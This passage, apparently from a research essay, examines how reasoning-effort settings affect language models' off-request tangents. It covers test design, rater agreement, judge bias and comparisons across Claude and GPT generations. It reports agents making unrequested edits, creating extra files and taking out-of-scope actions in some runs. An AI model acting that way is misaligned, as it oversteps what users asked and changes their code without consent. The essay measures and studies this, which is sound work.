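If differences in the full test vary as much as they do in this pilot, Miller's formula implies that the test needs about 36 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference. Adding tasks helps more than adding runs per task. In Miller's example, where answers are scored as correct or incorrect, running each question twice instead of once reduces the variance by a third, and running it four times halves it, but more runs can't reduce it by more than two thirds.

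Even if the interval had included zero, it would not show that effort makes no difference. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a method for setting the largest unimportant difference in advance and testing whether the result stays within it. For example, a researcher might decide that a difference of two points either way is unimportant, and call the share flat only if the whole interval lies between −2 and +2. The method also includes comparing two samples from the same model, where no true difference exists. Here that would mean running two batches at low effort, and any clear difference between them would indicate a fault in the test.

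### Agreement between raters

Suppose two people label the same 200 units, and the researcher groups the four labels into on-request and off-request:

| | Rater B: on-request | Rater B: off-request |
|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: on-request** | 168 | 8 |
| **Rater A: off-request** | 10 | 14 |

They agree on 182 units, or 91%. But tangents are rare, so two people who labelled nearly everything on-request without reading it would also agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

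`κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)`

Rater A marked 12% of the units off-request and rater B marked 11%, so chance agreement is 0.12 × 0.11 + 0.88 × 0.89, or about 0.80. Kappa is therefore 0.56, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. At least one rater marked 32 units off-request, but both marked only 14 of them. The rating instructions need revision before these raters can measure a difference of a few percentage points.

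Real labels show the same gap between raw agreement and kappa. In Goel and colleagues' study, two model judges classified an agent's steps as debugging or not. They agreed 89.1% of the time, but kappa was only 0.55. On the 80 blocks prepared for human labelling, the judges agreed on 72, with a kappa of 0.63. Qu and colleagues report a higher kappa of 0.73 for a second labelling of 50 runs, perhaps because they had defined the forbidden actions in advance.

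Disagreements between raters are easiest to reduce at the boundary that affects the result, which is between "supporting" and "unrequested but useful". Labelling a test run "required" instead of "supporting" doesn't change the tangent share. Raters should therefore practise on borderline cases, such as running a shop's entire test suite after a one-character fix. A third person can settle the remaining disagreements, and the researcher can also calculate the result separately from each rater's labels. If higher effort increases tangents by one rater's labels but not the other's, the result is inconclusive.

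### Using a model as the judge

A thousand responses with 20 units each need 20,000 labels, so most researchers would want a model to do much of the labelling. Some labels require no judgement, and ordinary software can assign those. *SNARE* (2026) automatically flags files that an agent adds or deletes without a request, along with other forbidden actions. It flagged 19.51% of 10,000 runs, but it concentrated on scenarios that had triggered the behaviour before, so this figure does not estimate the rate in ordinary use. Such a check would also miss unneeded edits inside a file that the agent was supposed to change.

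For the remaining labels, the most serious risk is a judge whose errors depend on length. Suppose the true tangent share is 5% at every length, and a judge catches 80% of off-request units but also wrongly flags 5% of the others. It would flag 8.75% of all units. If it wrongly flags 8% of the other units in long responses, it would flag 11.6% of all units there. The judge's errors alone would produce this difference of nearly three points, which could be mistaken for an effect of effort.

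Studies disagree about how common length bias is. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 model judges on pairs of answers and found almost no correlation between the difference in length and the verdict (below 0.011 for every judge). *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) gave five judges 50 pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other and the correct verdict was a tie. The bias score, which is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one, was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4.

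Gemini 2.5 Pro was in both studies and looked unbiased in the first. Norman and colleagues used ordinary answers, which differ in quality as well as length, so a preference for padding could be hard to detect. Soumik's pairs are more relevant here because they add length without changing the score an answer deserves. But choosing the better of two answers is a different task from labelling a unit, so neither result predicts how well a judge would do in this test.

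Formatting can matter even more than length. In a small sample, four of Soumik's five judges chose an answer with headings and lists over the same content in plain prose 73% to 97% of the time, compared with 57% for two people. Claude Fable 5 can write replies with more formatting at higher effort, so the researcher should strip it before the judge sees them.

The judge also needs testing on the actual task. One way is to add known irrelevant statements to one copy of each baseline and harmless repetition of the same length to another. A good judge flags only the irrelevant statements. People should then label a random sample of real responses from every effort level, so that the researcher can compare the judge's error rates at low and high effort.

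Asking the judge twice is not a substitute for this. Two of the judges in Norman and colleagues' study gave nearly the same verdicts when asked again, but strongly favoured an answer because of its position in the pair. Good results on another benchmark aren't enough either. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of the 21 judges on one benchmark and 20th on another.

### Ambiguous requests and necessary exploration

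If a request is vague, a response may look like a tangent only because the rater understood the request differently. Spelling out the limits in the prompt can fix this, but it also changes what the test measures. When Qu and colleagues told Claude Code exactly what it was authorised to do, it took no out-of-scope actions. On the same scenarios without that passage, it took out-of-scope actions in 17.1% of runs. The version with the passage tests whether an agent obeys a stated limit, while the version without it tests whether the agent can work out a reasonable limit.

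An effort test should therefore include both versions, identical except for the sentence that states the limit. This would also test Latitude's suggestion that higher effort makes a model follow scope instructions more closely.

A rater who knows the solution can mistake unsuccessful exploration for drift. For example, an agent investigating a delivery charge may have a good reason to open the tax settings file, even if it turns out to be irrelevant. Raters should judge each step by what the agent knew at the time, ideally before they see how the run ended. If a competent programmer could have expected the file to help, reading it is supporting work.

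The agent's response to the idea needs its own label. *Adversarial Review* (2026), which tests a system where models debate a proposed change, describes a task that required adding one option to a Python library. A single model solved it with a 24-line patch. In the debating system, a reviewer asked "what if the user calls read() separately?", and the main agent added code for that case and removed an existing setting. The resulting 32-line patch failed the hidden tests. The question was reasonable exploration, but the additional edits were off-request. The patch was just eight lines longer, so measuring only the excess length would have made a damaging tangent look minor.

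### Hidden reasoning and token counts

For many commercial models, researchers can't calculate what share of the reasoning is tangents, because they see only a summary or nothing. A summary might leave out a long digression or give a whole sentence to a brief one. Tests of these models should therefore cover only answers and actions, and researchers should study what the reasoning is about only in open models whose full reasoning is available.

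The amount of reasoning is easier to measure. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, the developer interface reports how many thinking tokens Claude produced, even when it hides the text. Anthropic also says that no effort level guarantees any thinking on a given request. Researchers should still count high-effort responses that contain no thinking as high effort, because excluding them would measure what happens when the model decides to think rather than what the setting does.

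Results should also be plotted against tokens used, because the same effort level can involve different amounts of work on different models. Suppose that at medium effort, model A uses 4,000 tokens and has a tangent share of 6%, while model B uses 15,000 tokens and has a tangent share of 9%. If model A also reaches 9% when a higher effort level takes it to 15,000 tokens, the two models drift equally at the same token count, even though model B looks worse at medium effort.

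Each point on the plot should be the average for one effort level, with tokens on the horizontal axis and tangent share on the vertical. A plot of individual responses would have the same problem as Gema and colleagues' data, where a response may be long because it went wrong. Models divide text into tokens differently, so comparisons between companies are safer with a second plot that has cost on the horizontal axis. For visible text, counting characters instead of tokens avoids this difference.

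### Choosing the best level afterwards

An effort sweep produces five average tangent shares per model, and the lowest is partly luck, as with the best FrontierCode scores. Suppose the true share is 8% at all five levels, and each estimate has an independent standard error of 1.3 points. The lowest estimate will average about 6.5%, so reporting only that one makes the level look better than it is. The bias is usually larger for models with more effort levels, so ranking models by their best level is also unfair.

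Five levels also allow ten pairwise comparisons, some of which may look significant by chance. The researcher can name one main comparison in advance, such as low against high, and correct the others. *evalci* applies Holm's method to every comparison. With ten comparisons, the method requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/10, the next smallest to be below 0.05/9, and so on until one fails.

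A researcher can choose which effort level to recommend using half of the tasks, then measure the tangent share at that level on the other half, so that luck in the first half doesn't bias the measurement.

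## Whether newer models differ

A newer model may use fewer tokens than its predecessor, score higher, or produce fewer tangents. Developers often publish token counts and scores, but only a count of tangents can show whether drift has decreased. A model that repairs the web shop in half the tokens may still rename a function that the request didn't mention.

### The same level on different models

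The same effort level can stand for different amounts of work in different models, so comparing two models at "high" may not be fair. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, Opus 5.5 at medium effort matches or beats Claude Opus 5 at high on coding and office work, and on several coding tests it comes close even at low. The gap is wider on dense charts, where Opus 5.5 at its lowest level read values more accurately than Opus 5 at its highest, with a small fraction of the output tokens.

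Other updates have shifted effort levels in the same direction. Anthropic describes Claude Sonnet 5 at medium effort as comparable to Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high effort. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* advises developers to re-evaluate low and medium effort before going higher, because GPT-5.5 reasons more efficiently than GPT-5.4.

The default effort level can also differ between models. Unless the developer chooses a level, Opus 5 runs at high and Opus 5.5 at medium, so upgrading changes both the model and the effort. If the new model then changes less of the code, the lower effort could be the reason.

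Anthropic says that Opus 5.5 tends to finish the same task with fewer tokens than Opus 5, but also that it thinks more per turn at a given effort level, especially at xhigh and max, and that developers who keep their old setting should expect more output tokens. These statements can both be true if Opus 5.5 uses fewer tokens because it needs fewer turns and runs at a lower effort level. Suppose Opus 5 at high takes 20 turns of 2,000 tokens, or 40,000 in total, and Opus 5.5 needs only 14 turns. Opus 5.5 would then use 25,200 tokens at medium, with 1,800 per turn, and 44,800 at high, with 3,200 per turn.

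### Equal tokens, equal cost or equal success

A fair comparison has to hold something other than the level name constant, and the choice can change the verdict. In this invented example, the newer model costs twice as much per token but solves more tasks:

| Model and level | Tokens per task | Cost per task | Tasks solved | Off-request edits per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older, high | 40,000 | $0.40 | 70% | 0.6 |
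| Newer, low | 20,000 | $0.40 | 70% | 0.3 |
| Newer, medium | 40,000 | $0.80 | 75% | 0.6 |
| Newer, high | 80,000 | $1.60 | 80% | 1.0 |

At high reasoning effort, the newer model makes two thirds more off-request edits than the older one. When both use 40,000 tokens per task, they make the same number. When both cost $0.40 or both have a 70% success rate, the newer model makes half as many as the older one.

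Comparing models at the same settings is most useful to someone who plans to switch models without changing the settings. Comparing them at equal token counts is better for finding out whether a model drifts less for the amount of work it does. Most users probably care more about a comparison at equal success rates, since they can choose the cheapest effort level that does the job well enough.

Two models can each solve 70% of the tasks without solving the same ones. Harder tasks may need larger patches, which leave more room for unrequested changes, so a researcher should also compare the models' tangents on the tasks that both solved.

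Martin reports that on CursorBench 3.2, a coding benchmark, Claude Fable 5.1 at low effort matched its predecessor, Fable 5, at high effort for a third of the cost. Part of the saving came from a lower price for reading stored prompts ($0.25 per million tokens instead of $1.00). At Fable 5's prices, Fable 5.1 would still have cost about 40% less, because it did less work per task. This is good evidence that Fable 5.1 is more efficient, but the work it omitted could have been useful checks, needless checks or unrequested edits.

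### Claude Opus from 4.5 to 5.5

Anthropic's descriptions of its Opus models do not suggest that drift has steadily declined. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 tend to overengineer, and may, for example, create extra files or make code more abstract or flexible than the user asked. Opus 4.6 also explores more before starting work than earlier models did, especially at higher effort, and may follow several lines of research unprompted.

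Anthropic describes the next two models as more restrained, at least at lower effort. It says that Opus 4.7 follows effort levels more strictly than Opus 4.6 and, at lower levels, does only what was requested. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8* says the same of Opus 4.8 at low and medium effort. It also describes the model as more literal, so it does not infer requests the user didn't make. This restraint means the model may think too little about moderately complex tasks at low effort. At max effort, it is sometimes prone to overthinking.

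Anthropic's wording implies that Opus 4.8 may go beyond the request at high effort and above, but Anthropic does not say so directly or give figures. Anthropic recommends xhigh for most coding work, so many users would have been running the model above the effort levels at which Anthropic says it stays within the request.

Opus 5 then seems to have become less restrained again. Anthropic warns that it takes unrequested steps and blames its extra edits for the FrontierCode decline. Anthropic also says that Opus 4.8 tends to start few subagents (additional agents that take on part of a task), while Opus 5 delegates more readily than earlier models, which multiplies the time and cost of small tasks. Opus 5 is the more capable model, so greater ability evidently does not guarantee closer attention to the request.

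Anthropic's guide for Opus 5.5 begins with a list of problems users may notice, and scope expansion is not on it. Two of the problems are closer to the opposite. An unattended agent may stop partway through a long task, and an agent working across several apps may miss information that the task didn't point to. This could mean that Opus 5.5 stays closer to the request than Opus 5, but Anthropic also says its advice for Opus 5, including the instruction to stay in scope, is a reasonable starting point for Opus 5.5.

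FrontierCode scores don't establish whether newer models differ. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 both scored highest at medium effort, but Opus 5.5 at medium is roughly as capable as Opus 5 at high, so the two peaks may represent different amounts of work.

Opus 5.5 also still does reasoning that some tasks don't need. Martin describes trying to cut its costs on LegalBench, a set of legal tasks, by setting effort to low, storing part of the prompt for reuse and processing requests in batches. Thinking tokens fell by about 84%, while accuracy changed by less than a point. The lower effort level probably caused most of that drop in thinking, since the other two changes mainly affect price.

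### Two effort sweeps on Opus 4.7

Independent tests of Opus 4.7 disagree about which effort level is best. Stet (2026) ran the model at all five levels on 29 real tasks from one software project, GraphQL-go-tools. Medium did best on pass rate, code-review quality and equivalence (presumably to the project's own changes). The three higher levels cost more without improving the results. Anthropic recommends starting at xhigh for coding.

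Each of the 29 tasks counts for more than three percentage points, so the ranking of neighbouring levels could easily change in another test. Stet's result still gives users a reason to check whether xhigh helps on their own code. Reviewers may have marked patches down for unrequested changes, but a general quality score doesn't show how often they did.

DuelLab's *Claude Opus 4.7 is the first Claude with a V-shaped effort curve* reports nearly the opposite result for games, with medium as the weakest level:

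| Model | No effort | Medium | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.3 | 71.8 | 71.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.6 | 63.0 | 73.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.4 | 65.3 | 83.0 |

These scores are hard to compare across effort levels because DuelLab rates models within each level, using a system like the Elo ratings in chess, so a model's rating depends on its opponents. Opus 4.7 may have played no worse at medium effort than without thinking, but faced rivals that had gained more from moderate effort. This explanation fits DuelLab's finding that Chinese open models were competitive at medium effort but clearly behind at the highest level. The V shape is therefore weak evidence that medium effort made Opus 4.7 play worse, and game results don't measure tangents.

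### Claude Fable and Sonnet

Anthropic links Fable 5's unrequested tidying and elaboration to higher effort. *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* describes similar behaviour in Fable 5.1 but doesn't specify an effort level. When a user asks for an open-ended feature, Fable 5.1 may also fix nearby code, extend behaviour that the task didn't mention, or add more test files than the change warrants.

Anthropic recommends instructing the model to report such things as possible follow-ups instead of acting on them. Anthropic found that this instruction substantially reduced unrequested additions and the amount of test code, with no measurable change in task success, but its guide gives no counts or effort level. The result shows that an instruction can reduce scope expansion in Fable 5.1, but not whether Fable 5.1 expands scope less than Fable 5 without the instruction.

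Some of Fable 5.1's other habits use more tokens without adding unrequested content, so they would show up in a token count but not in a comparison of the finished files. Anthropic says that at xhigh effort, and especially at max, the model may draft much of a long document in its thinking and then write it again as the reply. It is also more likely than Fable 5 to rewrite a whole file to make a small change, although the result is usually the same as if it had edited only the relevant part.

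Fable 5.1 writes fewer progress updates than Fable 5 during long runs of tool calls, especially at higher effort. The user may therefore see less text while the model does more work, which could make a tangent harder to notice before the model has finished.

Martin reports Fable 5.1's results at different effort levels on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very difficult questions from many disciplines. Without tools, raising the effort from low to max improved the score from about 53% to 61% and increased the cost per question from roughly $0.30 to $2.23. The last step to max added roughly half a percentage point to the score and 46% to the cost.

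These figures imply that the level below max cost about $1.53 per question and scored about 60.5%. Each additional percentage point up to that level cost about 16 cents per question, while the final half point cost 70 cents. Martin notes that this last gain is within the benchmark's normal variation between runs, so the extra money may have bought no improvement.

The flat end of the curve suggests that much of the extra reasoning at max effort was unnecessary on these questions. Some answers may still have changed from wrong to right and others from right to wrong. The exam scores only the final answer, so a long digression doesn't lower the score if the answer is correct.

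By contrast, Fable 5's score on FrontierCode's hardest tasks rose about 2.7-fold from low to max effort, for about 3.5 times the cost. The value of the top effort levels thus depends heavily on the task, and one model's exam scores across effort levels are a poor guide to how another model behaves as a coding agent.

Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5.2 achieves most of its capability gain by high effort, with uneven gains above that. Its recent predecessors often answer easy requests without thinking first, but Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 thinks before almost every reply at high effort and above. In Anthropic's tests, telling it to answer directly did not stop it from thinking at medium effort and above. Fable 5.2 may therefore reason about a simple question that an earlier model would have answered immediately, though perhaps only briefly.

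Anthropic lists "initiative and scope" among the ways Claude Sonnet 5.5 differs from Sonnet 5, and approvals and code ownership among the ways Fable 5.2 differs from earlier models. These topic names suggest that the newer models treat the limits of a task differently, but they don't show whether the models do more or less unrequested work. For well-specified coding-agent tasks, Anthropic recommends starting Sonnet 5.5 at medium effort, one level below its default, and moving to high for harder or longer tasks.

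### OpenAI's models

The clearest measured difference between generations is in the excess edits reported in *When Models Edit Too Much*. More reasoning increased the excess by 0.041 for GPT-5 and 0.068 for GPT-5.4, but not at all for GPT-5.5, which also had the smallest excess of the three at the highest effort.

This is evidence that a newer model can drift less, at least in small repairs. The improvement was not steady, because GPT-5.4 responded more strongly to effort than GPT-5 did. The improvement was also smaller than the remaining gap between GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

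OpenAI's guides to GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 describe related habits but give no rates, so they can't show whether the improvement in GPT-5.5 continued.

Researchers comparing these models' written answers also have to control for verbosity. OpenAI sets GPT-5.5's verbosity to medium by default and says low is often a better starting point for concise responses. If one model runs at low verbosity and another at medium, a difference in padding may come from that setting rather than from the models' reasoning.

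More time at the top effort levels often brings little benefit. *Finding the Performance–Cost–Speed Sweet Spot With LLMs* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol took about 88 hours to complete a full test set at high effort and 150 at xhigh, where it scored two points higher. At max it took roughly 270 hours. Opus 5 scored about 63 at both xhigh and max, but took about 87 hours longer at max. The figures don't show whether the models spent the added hours on checks, dead ends or unrequested changes.

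### Effort in web research

Web research differs from coding in that an agent may lack information rather than reasoning. *Effort is not a difficulty setting* (Saxton, 2026) cites an early 2026 comparison by FutureSearch, a company that tests AI research agents. FutureSearch gave four leading models more than 150 real web research tasks at different effort levels. For three of them, higher effort cost significantly more but produced "equal or worse scores".

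FutureSearch's explanation for the equal scores is that deliberation doesn't help when the agent's main difficulty is finding the information. An agent that hasn't found the page with last year's sales figures can spend thousands of tokens discussing what they might be and still not know them. The explanation is plausible, but the scores don't show what the extra tokens contained. The agents could have repeated searches, weighed sources more carefully or pursued unrelated subjects.

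Claude Opus 4.6 did gain a little from higher effort. FutureSearch's *Pareto frontiers for cost and speed on Deep Research Bench* reports that its accuracy rose from 53.1% at low effort to 55% at high effort, while the cost per task rose from $0.24 to $0.55. The 1.9-point gain may be worth the extra cost when mistakes are expensive, but it could also be due to chance.

A lower effort level can cost more. In FutureSearch's *LLM Cost vs. Accuracy*, Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.504 at minimal effort and 0.499 at low, but minimal cost about twice as much ($0.103 per task, compared with $0.051). Perhaps the model searched more when it planned less, although the cost and score alone can't confirm this. Comparing two models at "minimal" could therefore mislead readers about how much work each one did.

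Easy tests can also hide differences between effort levels. Saxton ran one mid-tier model at low, medium and high effort, three times each, on a coding task with eight planted faults and on ten maths and counting problems. All 18 runs got full marks. High effort took roughly 50% longer than low effort on the code, and a third longer on the maths and counting. As models improve, they will get full marks at every effort level on more tests, and only the time will differ. Researchers could still measure tangents on such tests by inspecting the patches and answers.

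### Documented and measured drift

The table separates developers' descriptions from researchers' measurements. The measured column gives the average excess edits reported in *When Models Edit Too Much* for prompts without the clause about preserving the original code. The first figure is for little or no reasoning, and the second is for the highest effort tested. A value of 0 would mean the model made no more edits than the minimal fix.

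| Model | Default level | Documented drift | Measured drift | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | high | | 0.101 → 0.094 | *When Models Edit Too Much* |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | high | Can overthink some tasks at max | 0.070 → 0.075 | Anthropic; *When Models Edit Too Much* |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | high | Sometimes overthinks at max | | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | high | Can add unrequested steps or change the task | | Anthropic |
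| Claude Opus 5.5 | medium | Scope expansion not on the guide's list of problems | | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 | high | Unrequested tidying and elaboration at higher effort | | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | high | Unrequested fixes and extra test files | | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | high | Approvals and code ownership listed as differences | | Anthropic |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | high | "Initiative and scope" listed as a difference | | Anthropic |
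| GPT-5 | medium | Tangential tool calls, which lower effort can reduce | 0.397 → 0.438 | Kotha and colleagues; *When Models Edit Too Much* |

The measurements cover only short functions. They also compare only the lowest and highest effort levels, so they can't show whether drift increases gradually or mainly at the top of the range, as Anthropic describes for Opus 5.

Opus 5's drift has attracted the most attention, but its cell is empty because Anthropic has not published how many out-of-scope edits the model makes at each effort level.
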